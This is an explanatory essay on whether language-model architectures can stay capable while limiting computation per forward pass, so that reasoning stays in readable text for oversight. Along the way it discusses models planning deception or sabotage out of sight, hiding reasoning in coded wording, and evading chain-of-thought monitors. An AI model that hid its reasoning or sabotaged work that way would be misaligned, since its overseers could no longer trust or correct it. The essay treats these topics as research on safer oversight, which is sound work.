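# Can AI capabilities research favour architectures that are powerful overall but limited in each single computation?

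## How a language model computes, and three ways to limit each step

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. It produces text a small piece at a time, running the whole network once for each piece. A system built on such a network can be powerful because each run accomplishes a lot, or because the system writes down intermediate results and builds on them over thousands of runs. The difference matters to people who supervise AI systems because they can read what a model writes, while the numbers inside a single run are still hard to interpret. Some researchers would therefore like capable systems to rely on written intermediate results and do only a modest amount in each run.

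### From one token to the next

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In practice the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the book's example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after the text "So long and thanks for". A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

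Most current language models use a design called the transformer. Suppose the text so far ends with the tokens "thanks" and "for". The model looks up the embedding of "for", a list of numbers (a vector) a few thousand entries long that represents the token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, also called blocks, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, such as "thanks". The feed-forward part works on each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the vector, so the input to any part of a standard transformer is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the parts below it (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Attention Latent Feedback*). After the last layer, an output stage turns the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.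 The model does these calculations using numbers set during training, called its parameters or weights.

A chain of thought is the working that a model writes out before it answers. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, gives the example of finding two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. The model first writes out 5 and 5, notes that their product is 25, and then tries 3 and 7. It generates the working by the same process as the answer, with one forward pass for each token.

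### Why a single pass is shallow

Parallel computation splits work among many processors. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but with enough processors it takes only ten rounds of adding the numbers in pairs, then the sums in pairs, and so on. In serial computation, each step needs the result of the one before. For example, running a number through a scrambling function a thousand times, with each output as the next input, has no known shortcut of this kind, and more processors do not help. The serial depth of a computation is the length of its longest chain of such steps. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes the transformer as a design that does vast amounts of parallel work on a text but only limited serial work, unless it uses a chain of thought.

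The reason is that each layer can use only the results of lower layers. Suppose layer 15 of a 22-layer model produces a useful intermediate result while the model processes one token. At the next token, layers 16 to 22 can use that result through attention, but layers 1 to 15 cannot, because attention connects tokens only at the same depth. If layer 16 then develops the result further, only layers 17 to 22 can use the improved version at the token after that. Each addition moves the result at least one layer higher, so nothing more can be added after layer 22, however long the text is. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, call such stored results "depth-frozen".

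The final vector determines the next token, which enters the next pass at the bottom, where all 22 layers can work on it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that, in a standard transformer, feeding tokens back in is the only way for information to get from later layers to earlier ones. A response of T tokens from a model with L layers can therefore contain a serial chain of computation about T × L layers long, compared with only L layers in a single pass.

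*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a person who must solve a problem at a whiteboard, loses all memory every ten seconds, and may add one word to the board before each reset. Real systems keep a cache of attention data from earlier tokens, but only to save time, since a fresh pass over the same text would recreate the whole cache.

The person at the whiteboard may also do several sums in ten seconds and write down only the last. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, ...), each of which can be calculated from the ones before it. A procedure that computes one number per round writes out the whole sequence, but one that can compute two per round needs to write only every other number, so a reader never sees the rest. The written working is therefore a partial record even in a standard transformer,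 and the more the model can compute in one pass, the more the record can leave out.

### Depth, arithmetic and information

We use "step" to mean everything a system computes between one readable output and the next, which in a standard language model is one forward pass. People who describe steps as "weak" or "limited" tend to conflate three quantities that engineers can set separately.

Serial depth per step is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations a model can run before it produces something readable. In a standard transformer, the number of layers mostly determines this depth, though the operations inside each layer also affect it.

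Arithmetic per step is the total calculation done for one token, whether in series or in parallel. The usual measure is the number of active parameters, which are those the model uses for that token. A very wide network with few layers can do a lot of arithmetic at little depth. Depth can also increase without more arithmetic. Raschka describes *SMELT*, a September 2026 paper whose looped models apply the middle half of their layers twice. These models use narrower vectors, so arithmetic per token stays about the same while the chain of layers becomes 50% longer.

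The width of the route from the top of the network back to the bottom is the amount of information one step can pass to the next. One token can carry at most log₂ V bits, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. That is about 17 bits for an example model in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper, which has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) puts a written token at about 15 bits and the internal vector behind it at 40,960 bits (2,560 entries of 16 bits each), about 2,700 times as much. The larger figure is the most the vector could hold, which may be more than a model uses.

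Designs differ in which of these quantities they touch:

| Design | Serial depth of a step | Arithmetic per pass | From the top of one pass to the bottom of the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Number of layers | All parameters, once | One token |
| Mixture of experts | Number of layers | Selected parameters only | One token |
| Looped transformer | Number of layer applications, repeats included | Grows with every repeat | One token |
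| Latent reasoning | Layers × passes without text | As in a standard transformer, but many passes per step | A full vector, no token |
| Latent feedback | Number of layers, but unwritten chains can continue into the next pass | Almost unchanged | A token and a full vector |

A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative sub-networks, called experts, in each layer and uses only a few of them for each token. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, each layer has 64 experts and uses 8 per token, so about 11 billion of the model's 91 billion parameters are active for each token. This limits the arithmetic per token relative to the model's size. It doesn't cap the number of layers, and the route from the last layer back to the first remains as narrow as before.

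In latent reasoning, a model carries its intermediate results forward as vectors instead of text. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes the best-known version, Coconut. Ordinary decoding reduces the final vector to one word and discards whatever else the vector represented, such as other plausible continuations. Coconut feeds the vector straight back in as the next input. Each pass has the same depth as before, but the model can now run many passes without producing any text, and by the definition above they all belong to one step.

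The designs in the table's last row are newer and easier to misjudge. A latent-feedback model still writes a token at every pass, but it also hands its final vector on. In a standard transformer the input to pass t is just e(t), the embedding of the newest token. In the version that *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) sets out, it is

u(t) = e(t) + W · rms(h(t−1)),

where h(t−1) is the final vector of the previous pass, rms rescales it, and W is a matrix that the model learns. Wang and colleagues combine the two ingredients differently, with the token acting as a gate on the vector, and put the extra cost at under 1% of a forward pass. They stress that the serial depth of a whole response does not grow in order of magnitude: it is about T × L with or without feedback. That is true, but it is not reassuring for anyone who wants to read the working. In a standard transformer,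 a chain longer than L layers has to go through written tokens. With feedback it can go from vector to vector for the length of the response, alongside text that need not mention it. A cap on the number of layers then no longer caps the length of a hidden chain. Of the three quantities, the width of the route back is the one that makes the depth limit mean anything beyond a single pass.

Wang and colleagues explain that the narrow route exists because it lets developers train a transformer on all positions of a text at once. Nobody chose it for the sake of oversight, either. They add that the restriction has no benefit when the model generates text, because it has to go token by token anyway. Xiong and colleagues propose a design that gives every layer access to the deeper results of the previous token, and they list seven other designs from 2026 that open some route of this sort.

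### What looping does to a step

A looped transformer applies the same layers several times before it produces a token. This does more to expand each step than to limit it, even though such models are small for what they do.

Nanbeige4.2-3B, a July 2026 model with freely downloadable weights, uses the simplest form of this. As Raschka describes it, the input passes through 22 blocks, each with its own weights, and the result then passes through the same 22 blocks again in the same order. The model produces a token only after the 44th block application. It has the weights of 22 blocks and the depth of 44. A conventional model with 44 separate blocks would need about the same arithmetic per token and the same amount of cache, but would have to store roughly twice as many block weights.

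Looping therefore saves parameters by adding depth to each step. The Nanbeige LLM Lab (2026) says in *Nanbeige4.2-3B* that the purpose is to get more effective depth from a fixed parameter budget. Looping also makes the number of active parameters a poor measure of how much arithmetic a model does. According to Nanbeige's model card, the model has 4 billion parameters, 3 billion of them outside the embedding. Each token passes through the looped parameters twice, so a count of active parameters misses about half the computation.

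The model produces no readable output between its two passes through the stack of layers. The developers did monitor training signals at the halfway point, and in a Hugging Face discussion they described the first pass more as forming high-level representations than as a rough first round of reasoning.

Raschka's *looped depth sharing* counts a looped model's depth by splitting its stack of layers into three parts. If the first m layers run once, the next n layers run p times, and the last k layers run once, each token goes through m + n × p + k layer applications. For Nanbeige4.2-3B this is 0 + 22 × 2 + 0 = 44. Inkling 2 Mini, from Thinking Machines Lab, runs the middle 12 of its 24 layers three times, which makes 6 + 12 × 3 + 6 = 48. GLM-5.4, from Z.ai, runs 28 of its 78 layers twice, which makes 106. Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, from ByteDance, runs all 48 of its layers four times, which makes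 192.

The number of passes deserves particular attention because the stored weights do not determine it. In Nanbeige4.2-3B it is a configuration setting, set to two. In the Hugging Face discussion *Undocumented config params + two questions on loop depth and length-control RL*, a user asked the developers whether two was a hard limit. They replied that three loops had done better than two in small trials, but by too little to justify the extra computation, and that training had become unstable more often. They called the choice of two mainly an efficiency trade-off and said the next version would loop some layers two or more times. Other designs let whoever runs the model choose the number of loops. Raschka describes one such research model from 2025, with two blocks before the loop, four inside it and two after. Running these eight blocks with 8, 32 or 64 loops gives 36, 132 or 260 block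 applications per token.

A looped model thus has a per-step limit only if someone caps the number of loops. Nanbeige4.2-3B, capped at two loops, is about as limited in depth as an ordinary 44-layer model, even though it needs fewer weights. Without a cap, the operator can deepen each step by running as many loops as they are willing to pay for.

### The question

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the aim as a system with high serial depth overall but low opaque serial depth, meaning that its long chains of computation keep passing through something a person can read. A simple calculation suggests what the disadvantage might be. If a task needs 440 layer applications in series, a model that manages 44 per pass needs at least ten passes, and a model that manages 22 needs at least twenty. The shallower model has to generate more tokens in sequence, and at each extra step the newest result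 must fit into about 17 bits. Whether real tasks behave like this has to be tested. A shallower model might do just as well on work that is mostly parallel, but it might fail outright where the intermediate result can't be put into words.

The question is whether developers can limit what a language model does in each step without reducing what the whole system can do, counting all the text it is free to write. They could limit a step's depth, the amount of arithmetic it does, or the information it passes on outside the written text. A second question is how much extra computation, time and training these limits would require.

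## The argument for building strong systems from weak steps

The hope that weak parts can add up to a strong system that people can still supervise began with a training problem. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) considered tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. People can't reward a model for good answers if they can't tell them from bad ones. Their method, iterated amplification, builds up a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones.

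*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the simplest version. Let M be a model, and let Amp(M) be the procedure in which a person answers a question with M's help. The person might split a question about a drug into five questions about individual trials, ask M each one, and combine the answers. M is then trained to imitate Amp(M), and the cycle repeats with the improved M.

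The argument for weak steps relies only on amplification, the first half of this cycle. Amplification combines several weaker calls to a model into a strong answer, with readable questions and answers in between. The imitation stage then trains the model to produce such answers in a single call, where nobody can read the intermediate work. A developer who wants each step to stay weak would have to omit or limit the imitation stage.

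Stuhlmüller and Byun made a more general case in Ought's 2022 post *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Developers can train a system on its final results, or they can divide a task into steps that people understand and supervise each step. For example, they can divide the question of whether to take iron supplements into searching for trials, checking each one for relevance and bias, and combining those that pass. A person can check these steps without waiting years to learn whether the advice was good. A system trained on results alone may eventually find it easier to game the measure than to do the work. Stuhlmüller and Byun also come close to proposing a per-step limit, arguing that developers would know better what each component does if they could limit "the amount of black-box compute" and the amount of intermediate state that nobody can interpret.

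Later in 2022, a research direction called externalized reasoning oversight applied a similar idea to the chain of thought of a single model. The aim was to force a language model to think out loud and then to supervise its thinking. The most direct proposal was to give models fewer layers. It was clear from the start that such models could not compete if longer written reasoning did not make up for the lost depth.

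In *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications* (March 2023), Fabien Roger conjectured that the first systems able to automate all cognitive work would have language models at their core, that a single forward pass could not produce an effective plan to defeat humanity, and that these systems would solve complex tasks by writing English. He put the chance that all three are true at around 20% if such systems arrive before 2030. He also suggested that capabilities research on assembling systems from language models might be safer and more valuable than other capabilities research.

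A few months later, people had begun to build agents, programs that call a language model repeatedly to plan and act. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano wrote that if agents work better, "we will reach any given level of AI using weaker individual models". People can understand the subtasks and the messages that pass between them, so they can more easily see what the whole system is doing and intervene. He also expected less deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while it pursues other aims. He linked that risk to the complexity of whatever training optimises as a single unit.

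Christiano's claim holds capability fixed, but he knew that in practice better agents would attract investment and speed up the field. He guessed that the net effect was positive, but he discouraged people from accelerating agents as a way to improve safety. He also thought the claim had little relevance to systems that developers optimise end to end, in which each model call is only one part. The messages between calls in such a system need not mean anything to a person.

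He was comparing agents with larger models in general. The narrower question about single passes came up in March 2025, after *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning* (Arike, 2025) reviewed several designs that reason in vectors. The commenter nostalgebraist objected to comparing models of equal ability, and argued that GPT-4 could presumably do some things in one pass that GPT-3.5 could do only with written working, but people gave GPT-4 harder problems instead of asking it for less working. Arike replied that developers might still have several designs of roughly equal ability to choose from, and asked "what architecture has the weakest forward passes while still having acceptable capabilities?" Even if two models wrote the same amount, Arike would prefer the one with weaker passes, because it would be less able to form deceptive plans out of sight.

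In July 2025 Korbak and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere gave the underlying argument much wider backing. They distinguish between models that need to write out their reasoning to complete a task and models that merely tend to. A tendency can disappear with training or circumstances, so a monitor that relies on it will catch some misbehaviour but cannot provide strong evidence of safety. Limiting what a model can compute in each step is meant to make it need to write out its reasoning. They call the hoped-for result the "externalized reasoning property", which means that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can by default understand what it writes. They ask developers to consider monitorability when choosing an architecture, but do not ask them to make each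 pass weaker.

### Five premises and how to test them

Put together, these texts make an argument with five premises:

1. Dangerous planning needs long serial computation.
2. A limit on depth forces that computation into text.
3. The text keeps its ordinary meaning.
4. The cost in capability is bearable.
5. Developers will accept it.

If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about one in three.

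Roger tried to quantify the link between danger and serial computation. He assumed that models built before 2030 would have fewer than 2,000 layers, since deeper ones would cost too much to train, and he guessed that a plan to defeat humanity takes more than 2,000 operations in series. He compared this with human thought. A neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, and a person needs minutes to work out a complex deception, which makes more than 100,000 firings in a row. The comparison is loose, and Roger conceded that a trained network might need fewer serial steps than a brain does. An AI with exceptional hacking skills might also do great damage by following simple habits, without an elaborate plan.

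Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks probably require difficult reasoning, especially sabotage and other acts that depend on planning ahead and avoiding detection. They leave open whether this is true in general, because some dangerous acts take little reasoning and companies are giving AI systems more high-stakes work. A plan made without hostile intent can also cause harm as a side effect. A monitor that checks for bad intentions would find none, so it would have to work out the plan's consequences to detect the harm.

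The relevant evidence is how well models do dangerous tasks without writing out their reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for methods to establish that models "cannot cause catastrophes through single forward passes alone". Roger also proposed experiments with small networks, mathematical models and human subjects to find how few layers or reasoning steps a creative plan requires.

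The claim that a depth limit forces reasoning into writing rests mostly on architecture. Theorists can prove versions of it, and engineers can count the layers. The limit means that a model must write out some of a long chain of reasoning, but it doesn't determine which parts. Suppose an act of sabotage takes 5,000 operations in series, 4,900 of them ordinary programming, and a single pass allows 500. The model could write out the programming and do the remaining 100 operations, which decide where to put the flaw, inside one pass. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that even on a hard task, the visible reasoning may all look benign.

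A researcher can test how much a model relies on its written working by altering it and seeing whether the answer changes. A harder test uses a list of instructions such as "start with 4, add 3, double it, subtract 5". The researcher puts an error into one of the written intermediate values and trains the model to reach the right answer anyway. If depth limits how much a standard transformer can compute silently, it should fail once it has to redo enough steps without writing them down.

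A model could in principle use English words as a private code instead of with their ordinary meaning. According to Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, people can expect to understand a model's text if training pushed the model directly to imitate human writing or to look good to human readers, and if other training incentives were relatively weak. Roger is optimistic because a model learns most of what it knows from human text, so to reason in its own code, it would have to rebuild the circuits with which it reads, writes and reasons.

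*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers an easy check, in which another language model rates a chain of thought for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer). High ratings don't rule out a hidden code, because a coded message may also read well. Altering the text is a better test for a code. If paraphrasing the chain of thought while keeping its ordinary meaning makes the model that wrote it do much worse, that model was using something in the wording that readers did not see.

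*Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* explains why the obvious way to build a system with weak steps, training a small model to reason at length, is unlikely to be competitive. Models learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning, in which they try many answers and training strengthens whatever led to good ones. Ability grows much more slowly with computation used for this than with computation used for pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Some work, such as recalling a fact, also takes less computation inside a pass than in writing.

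The team therefore added exits at every fifth layer of a 28-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters instead, so that the model could skip the remaining layers and choose a token. On 50 school-level maths problems, one setting skipped 6.4% of the layers, or fewer than two per token on average. GPT-5 scored the coherence of the text at 7.5 out of 10, compared with 8.9 for the original model. Text from a setting that skipped 22.4% of the layers scored 1.1.

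These numbers are weak evidence against the premise. Training had so far taught the model only to reproduce its own full-depth output, so it could not have learned to compensate for shallower passes by writing more. The team was still developing the reinforcement learning meant to reward earlier exits. The design also lowers the average depth but not the maximum, since any token can still use all 28 layers. A fairer test would compare a shallow model with a deep one, giving both the same total computation and letting each write as much as helps it.

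Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledged that in vision and language, systems trained end to end had beaten systems with a more readable structure. But readable reasoning has commercial uses. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a post from the research group Aether, points out that it helps customers debug their prompts and companies detect misuse. The post still argues that companies would be unlikely to stick with readable reasoning for long if hidden reasoning turned out to be much more capable.

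Several groups have proposed shared rules for this choice. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers who deploy an architecture without monitorable reasoning should document the decision. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends standard, published evaluations of monitorability in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* calls for companies to report, with outside verification, how much latent reasoning their designs allow. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes a stricter view, that no company should ever give up monitorability for performance. The best evidence on this premise is what companies build when a less readable design would be more profitable. Public commitments are weaker evidence. Kahn (2026) reports one from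 OpenAI's chief scientist, made during the dispute over the Astra model, in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses*.

### The case for latent reasoning

Critics of the proposal often start by arguing that text is wasteful. *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs* says that for every token that makes progress, a model has to write several like "the" and "is", and that some useful thoughts may not fit into language at all. Researchers call reasoning in long unreadable chains of vectors "neuralese". *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* explains that neuralese is, in the limit, strictly more powerful than written reasoning, because a model that has both can use whichever works better. Economics may also be shifting in favour of neuralese. Designs that carry vectors from token to token are expensive to pretrain, but they have no such disadvantage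 in the later training that rewards whole answers, and companies now spend far more on that training than they used to.

Supporters of weak steps reply that greater power in principle has to outweigh its drawbacks. Designs that carry vectors forward give up the parallel training that standard transformers allow. A deeper model also takes longer to process each batch of data, and since training runs rarely last more than six months, it may train on less data. Nostalgebraist adds that a recurrent vector has a fixed size, whereas a written record grows with the problem. If a task requires a model to produce a thousand intermediate results and then compare them all, the vector may run out of room, while the text can hold them all and attention can look up any part of it. Roger thinks that choosing a single token at each pass is even useful, because it discards noise and commits the model to one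 line of reasoning.

These replies were stronger in 2025 than they are now. *13 Arguments* could still cite the absence of neuralese models that worked at scale as evidence. Developers have since released the looped models described above, and researchers have proposed ways to pass vectors from one pass to the next that need little compute. How close this comes to neuralese depends on the design. The post sets the threshold at 10,000 substantial serial operations, such as matrix multiplications, without readable output. It counts five per layer, which gives 470 for a 94-layer transformer. By the same count, a looped model that applies 260 blocks per token reaches 1,300, well below the threshold. A 94-layer model with latent feedback could cross it after 22 tokens. Looping a small, fixed number of times therefore allows much less unreadable serial computation than adding a high-bandwidth connection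 between passes.

Another objection is that the text is useful now but will lose its meaning. Korbak and colleagues themselves list the pressures that could cause this. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct results gives a model no incentive to keep its reasoning legible. Training that makes the reasoning look good may teach the model to leave things out. Even training aimed only at the final answer can alter the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Roger describes an incentive for hidden codes, because a model that can pack extra working into innocent-looking words gets more serial computation without using more tokens. If all this happens, developers who accept shallower models will have limited them for the sake of legibility that doesn't last.

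A depth limit doesn't prevent this, so defenders of written reasoning need a second safeguard. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) gives some reason to think they can have one. In the paper, training models explicitly for monitorability improved it across settings, including in models where it had already degraded. The paper leaves open how well the gains survive further training or deliberate evasion. It also separates three ways in which monitoring can fail: the text may lack the relevant information, the information may be there but hard to understand, or the monitor may draw the wrong conclusion from clear text. Better training or better monitors might repair the last two. Missing information is worse because no reader can recover it from the text alone, but a per-step limit makes this failure less likely. Developers can also watch for drift during training and return to an earlier version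 of the model, which is easier than reversing a choice of architecture.

Some people argue that latent reasoning could be better for safety. Latent thoughts look nothing like answers, so the effects of training on outputs might be less likely to spill over into them and make them misleading. A thought held in one vector might also be easier to decode than the same thought spread over a dozen tokens that have drifted away from English.

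This is a reasonable point about training pressure, but it doesn't require vectors. Developers could use one set of weights to write the reasoning and another to write the answer, and keep both in text. Latent reasoners in the style of Coconut use the same weights for thinking and answering, so they separate the two only partially. Their vectors also don't start out with a meaning that people share, so someone has to build a decoder and check it, which is hard without a written version for comparison.

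The most ambitious alternative is to read the model's internal states directly instead of depending on text. Supervisors will need tools for this whatever happens to chains of thought, because written reasoning is only a partial record. According to *What is neuralese?*, some of OpenAI's responses to its critics in 2026 argued that monitoring written reasoning was never a perfect or permanent solution, and that researchers should work on lasting ones. The post describes this answer as plausible but "suspiciously convenient" for the company.

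Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2025 that reliable, practical interpretability tools would require further research breakthroughs. A developer who gives up readable reasoning before those tools exist has neither the reasoning nor the tools. Weak steps would also make interpretability easier, since each step leaves less to decode, and Ought treats weak steps and interpretability as complementary for much the same reason. Written reasoning can help researchers test new tools, because they can check whether the parts of a text that matter to a human reader also stand out in the model's internal states.

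## What complexity theory proves about models of limited depth

Mathematicians can partly prove one premise of the argument, that a depth limit forces long computation into text. Their results come from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much time, memory or hardware it takes to solve them.

One small problem appears in much of this work. Given five objects in a row and a list of, say, 1,000 instructions for rearranging them, the task is to decide whether the objects end up in their original order. Each instruction, such as "swap the first two" or "move the last one to the front", is one of the 120 permutations of five objects.

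The obvious method is to carry out the instructions in order and keep track of the current arrangement. This takes 1,000 trivial steps. There are only 120 possible arrangements, so seven bits are enough to record the current one, and they fit in a single token.

A team can do the job in far fewer rounds. One permutation followed by another amounts to a single permutation, and it doesn't matter which neighbours the team combines first. So 500 people can each merge a pair in the first round, and repeated pairing leaves a single permutation after ten rounds in total, as in the addition of 1,024 numbers. The team must keep the list in order and can't just count how often each instruction occurs, because a swap followed by a move usually gives a different result from the same move followed by the swap.

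### Circuits and their classes

Theorists usually study such questions with Boolean circuits. A circuit is a loop-free network of gates, each of which takes in bits and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. A circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is how many of them a signal passes through on the longest route to the output.

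A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so theorists consider a family with one circuit for each input length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n. They let the size grow polynomially, like n² or n³, but not like 2ⁿ. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) defines the two classes that matter most for transformers. In AC⁰, the depth stays the same however long the input gets, and AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs. TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which make it possible to count because they output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

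NC¹ limits each gate to two inputs but lets the depth grow in proportion to the logarithm of n. P contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, with no limit on depth. Each class in the sequence AC⁰, TC⁰, NC¹, P contains the one before it.

The permutation problem belongs to NC¹. Merging two permutations of five objects takes a small circuit of fixed depth, and the team method stacks about log₂ n of these circuits. It is not known whether TC⁰ circuits can also solve the problem. David Barrington proved in 1986 that a very shallow circuit can translate any problem in NC¹ into a list of permutations of five objects. If TC⁰ circuits could solve the permutation problem for lists of every length, they could solve everything in NC¹.

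Theorists have proved that AC⁰ is smaller than TC⁰, since AC⁰ circuits can't compute a majority. Most believe that TC⁰ is also smaller than NC¹, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that TC⁰ could still equal P.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves the basic theorem about transformers. TC⁰ circuits can simulate any transformer that has a fixed number of layers and answers as soon as it has read its input, provided that its internal numbers have a length in bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input. This is enough bits for one number to point to any position in the text, but too few to hold the whole text.

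A layer mostly multiplies numbers and takes weighted averages over all positions, and circuits with majority-type gates can do both at a fixed depth. A model with L layers is a stack of L such circuits, so its total depth stays fixed if L doesn't grow with the input.

So if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the permutation problem at every length, whatever its weights. Merrill and Sabharwal list other problems that such a model cannot solve exactly under similar assumptions, including systems of linear equations and a standard form of AI planning. They suspect that any architecture as parallel as the transformer has similar limits.

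Real models store numbers in a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that such models fall within AC⁰ if they round after every addition. This limit does not depend on an unproved assumption, because AC⁰ circuits provably cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s.

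Adding blank tokens after the question gives a model more positions at which to compute, but it doesn't remove the limit imposed by fixed depth. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that a fixed-depth model with polynomially many blanks can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. The model uses each blank to try one combination of values, and it tries them all at once. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, found that the result still holds when the type of attention or the width of the vectors changes. Only numerical precision and depth affected which class of problems the model could solve.

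*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on small transformers, using the 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. Models that wrote out each intermediate arrangement were always right, on lists of up to 128 permutations. When the written arrangements were replaced with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%, close to the 1.67% expected from random guessing.

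### What written steps add

A model that can write solves the permutation problem easily by writing the current arrangement after each instruction. Each new token depends only on the last arrangement and the next instruction. The work takes 1,000 forward passes, but even a very shallow network can do each one.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the number of steps it can write before answering. If that number grows in proportion to the input's length, a transformer can recognise every regular language. These are the problems that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading the input once from left to right, and they include the permutation problem, which takes 120 states. If the number of steps can grow polynomially with the input's length, a transformer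 can solve exactly the problems in P. The proofs assume slightly idealised forms of attention and normalisation.

In Li and colleagues' proof, a transformer gets around the depth limit by writing down intermediate results. To simulate any circuit with T gates, however deep, it writes T tokens, each giving the output of one gate. For each token, attention fetches the gate's inputs and the feed-forward part computes its output. Each result goes back in at the bottom of the network as a token, so its original depth in the circuit no longer matters.

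They also trained transformers to combine permutations of five objects. Models that wrote out the partial results solved the task, while models that answered directly were right about 20% of the time in most settings, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. Written steps also give a model more to learn from, so the team trained a third version to predict the partial results without being able to read them back. It did not solve the task well. One layer was enough for another serial task, repeatedly squaring a number, if the model could write out its steps.

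This is the theory's most encouraging result for anyone who wants to limit each step, because a shallow transformer with no limit on how much it can write can still solve every problem in P. But it may need a great many steps. A construction that computes one gate per token wastes most of a large network's parallel capacity, and Merrill and Sabharwal expect that a polynomial number of passes through a large model would often take too much compute to be practical.

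Writing a few intermediate steps doesn't expand the class of problems that a model of limited depth can solve. If a model may write only ten tokens, each 0 or 1, there are 1,024 possible texts, so a shallow circuit can check them all in parallel, find the one the model would have written, and read off the answer. When the number of steps grows only like log n, where n is the input length, the number of possible texts grows polynomially, and the whole procedure stays within TC⁰. This method fails for 1,000 binary tokens because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, too many to check.

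Amiri, Huang and colleagues began a systematic search for the minimum number of written steps in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025). *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) summarises the known results. The steps needed to multiply numbers, find a median or check whether a string has an odd number of 1s grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. Checking whether one point in a network leads to another takes at least about E × log V steps, where E is the number of links and V the number of points. For 1,000 points and 5,000 links, this is about 50,000 steps, give or take a constant factor.

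These minimums hold for attention restricted to one position at a time. With ordinary averaging, a transformer could in principle count the 1s in a single pass. But Amiri and colleagues note that transformers in experiments seem to need written steps for the odd-or-even problem and multiplication, although both are in TC⁰.

The theorems also leave open which results a model writes down. A model that can merge 30 permutations in one pass could write every thirtieth arrangement and finish a list of 1,000 with 34 tokens, much like the procedure that writes only every other Catalan number. He and colleagues tried to train models to write only every k-th arrangement, but these models did no better than guessing, even though four-layer models with no written steps could track about 30 permutations. Training may explain the difference, since the models without written steps had the correct arrangement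 as a target at every position. We shouldn't assume that larger models can't learn to skip arrangements.

The proofs don't require the chain to be readable by a person, as He et al. say explicitly. A model could number the 120 arrangements in any order and write the numbers.

### Loops and latent steps

A looped transformer can follow the team method directly. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) constructs a transformer that recognises any regular language on inputs of any length n. It repeats a block of eight layers about log₂ n times, then applies nine more layers. For 1,000 permutations, it loops ten times, for a total of 89 layer applications.

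They did the same for graph connectivity, the question of whether a path leads from one point in a network to another. The model first marks every pair of points joined by a direct link. It then checks every possible midpoint to find the pairs joined by a path of up to two links, and repeats this for paths of up to four links, eight, and so on. Ten doublings cover every path of up to 1,024 links.

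So log n loops can solve problems that log n written steps cannot, if the usual beliefs about the classes are right. This is because each loop can pass on more information than a written step. Ten written tokens can record ten arrangements, while each of ten loops updates the vectors at all 1,000 positions, so the first loop can store 500 merged permutations, the second 250, and so on. *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025) also cites a proof that T loops can reproduce anything a model does in T written steps.

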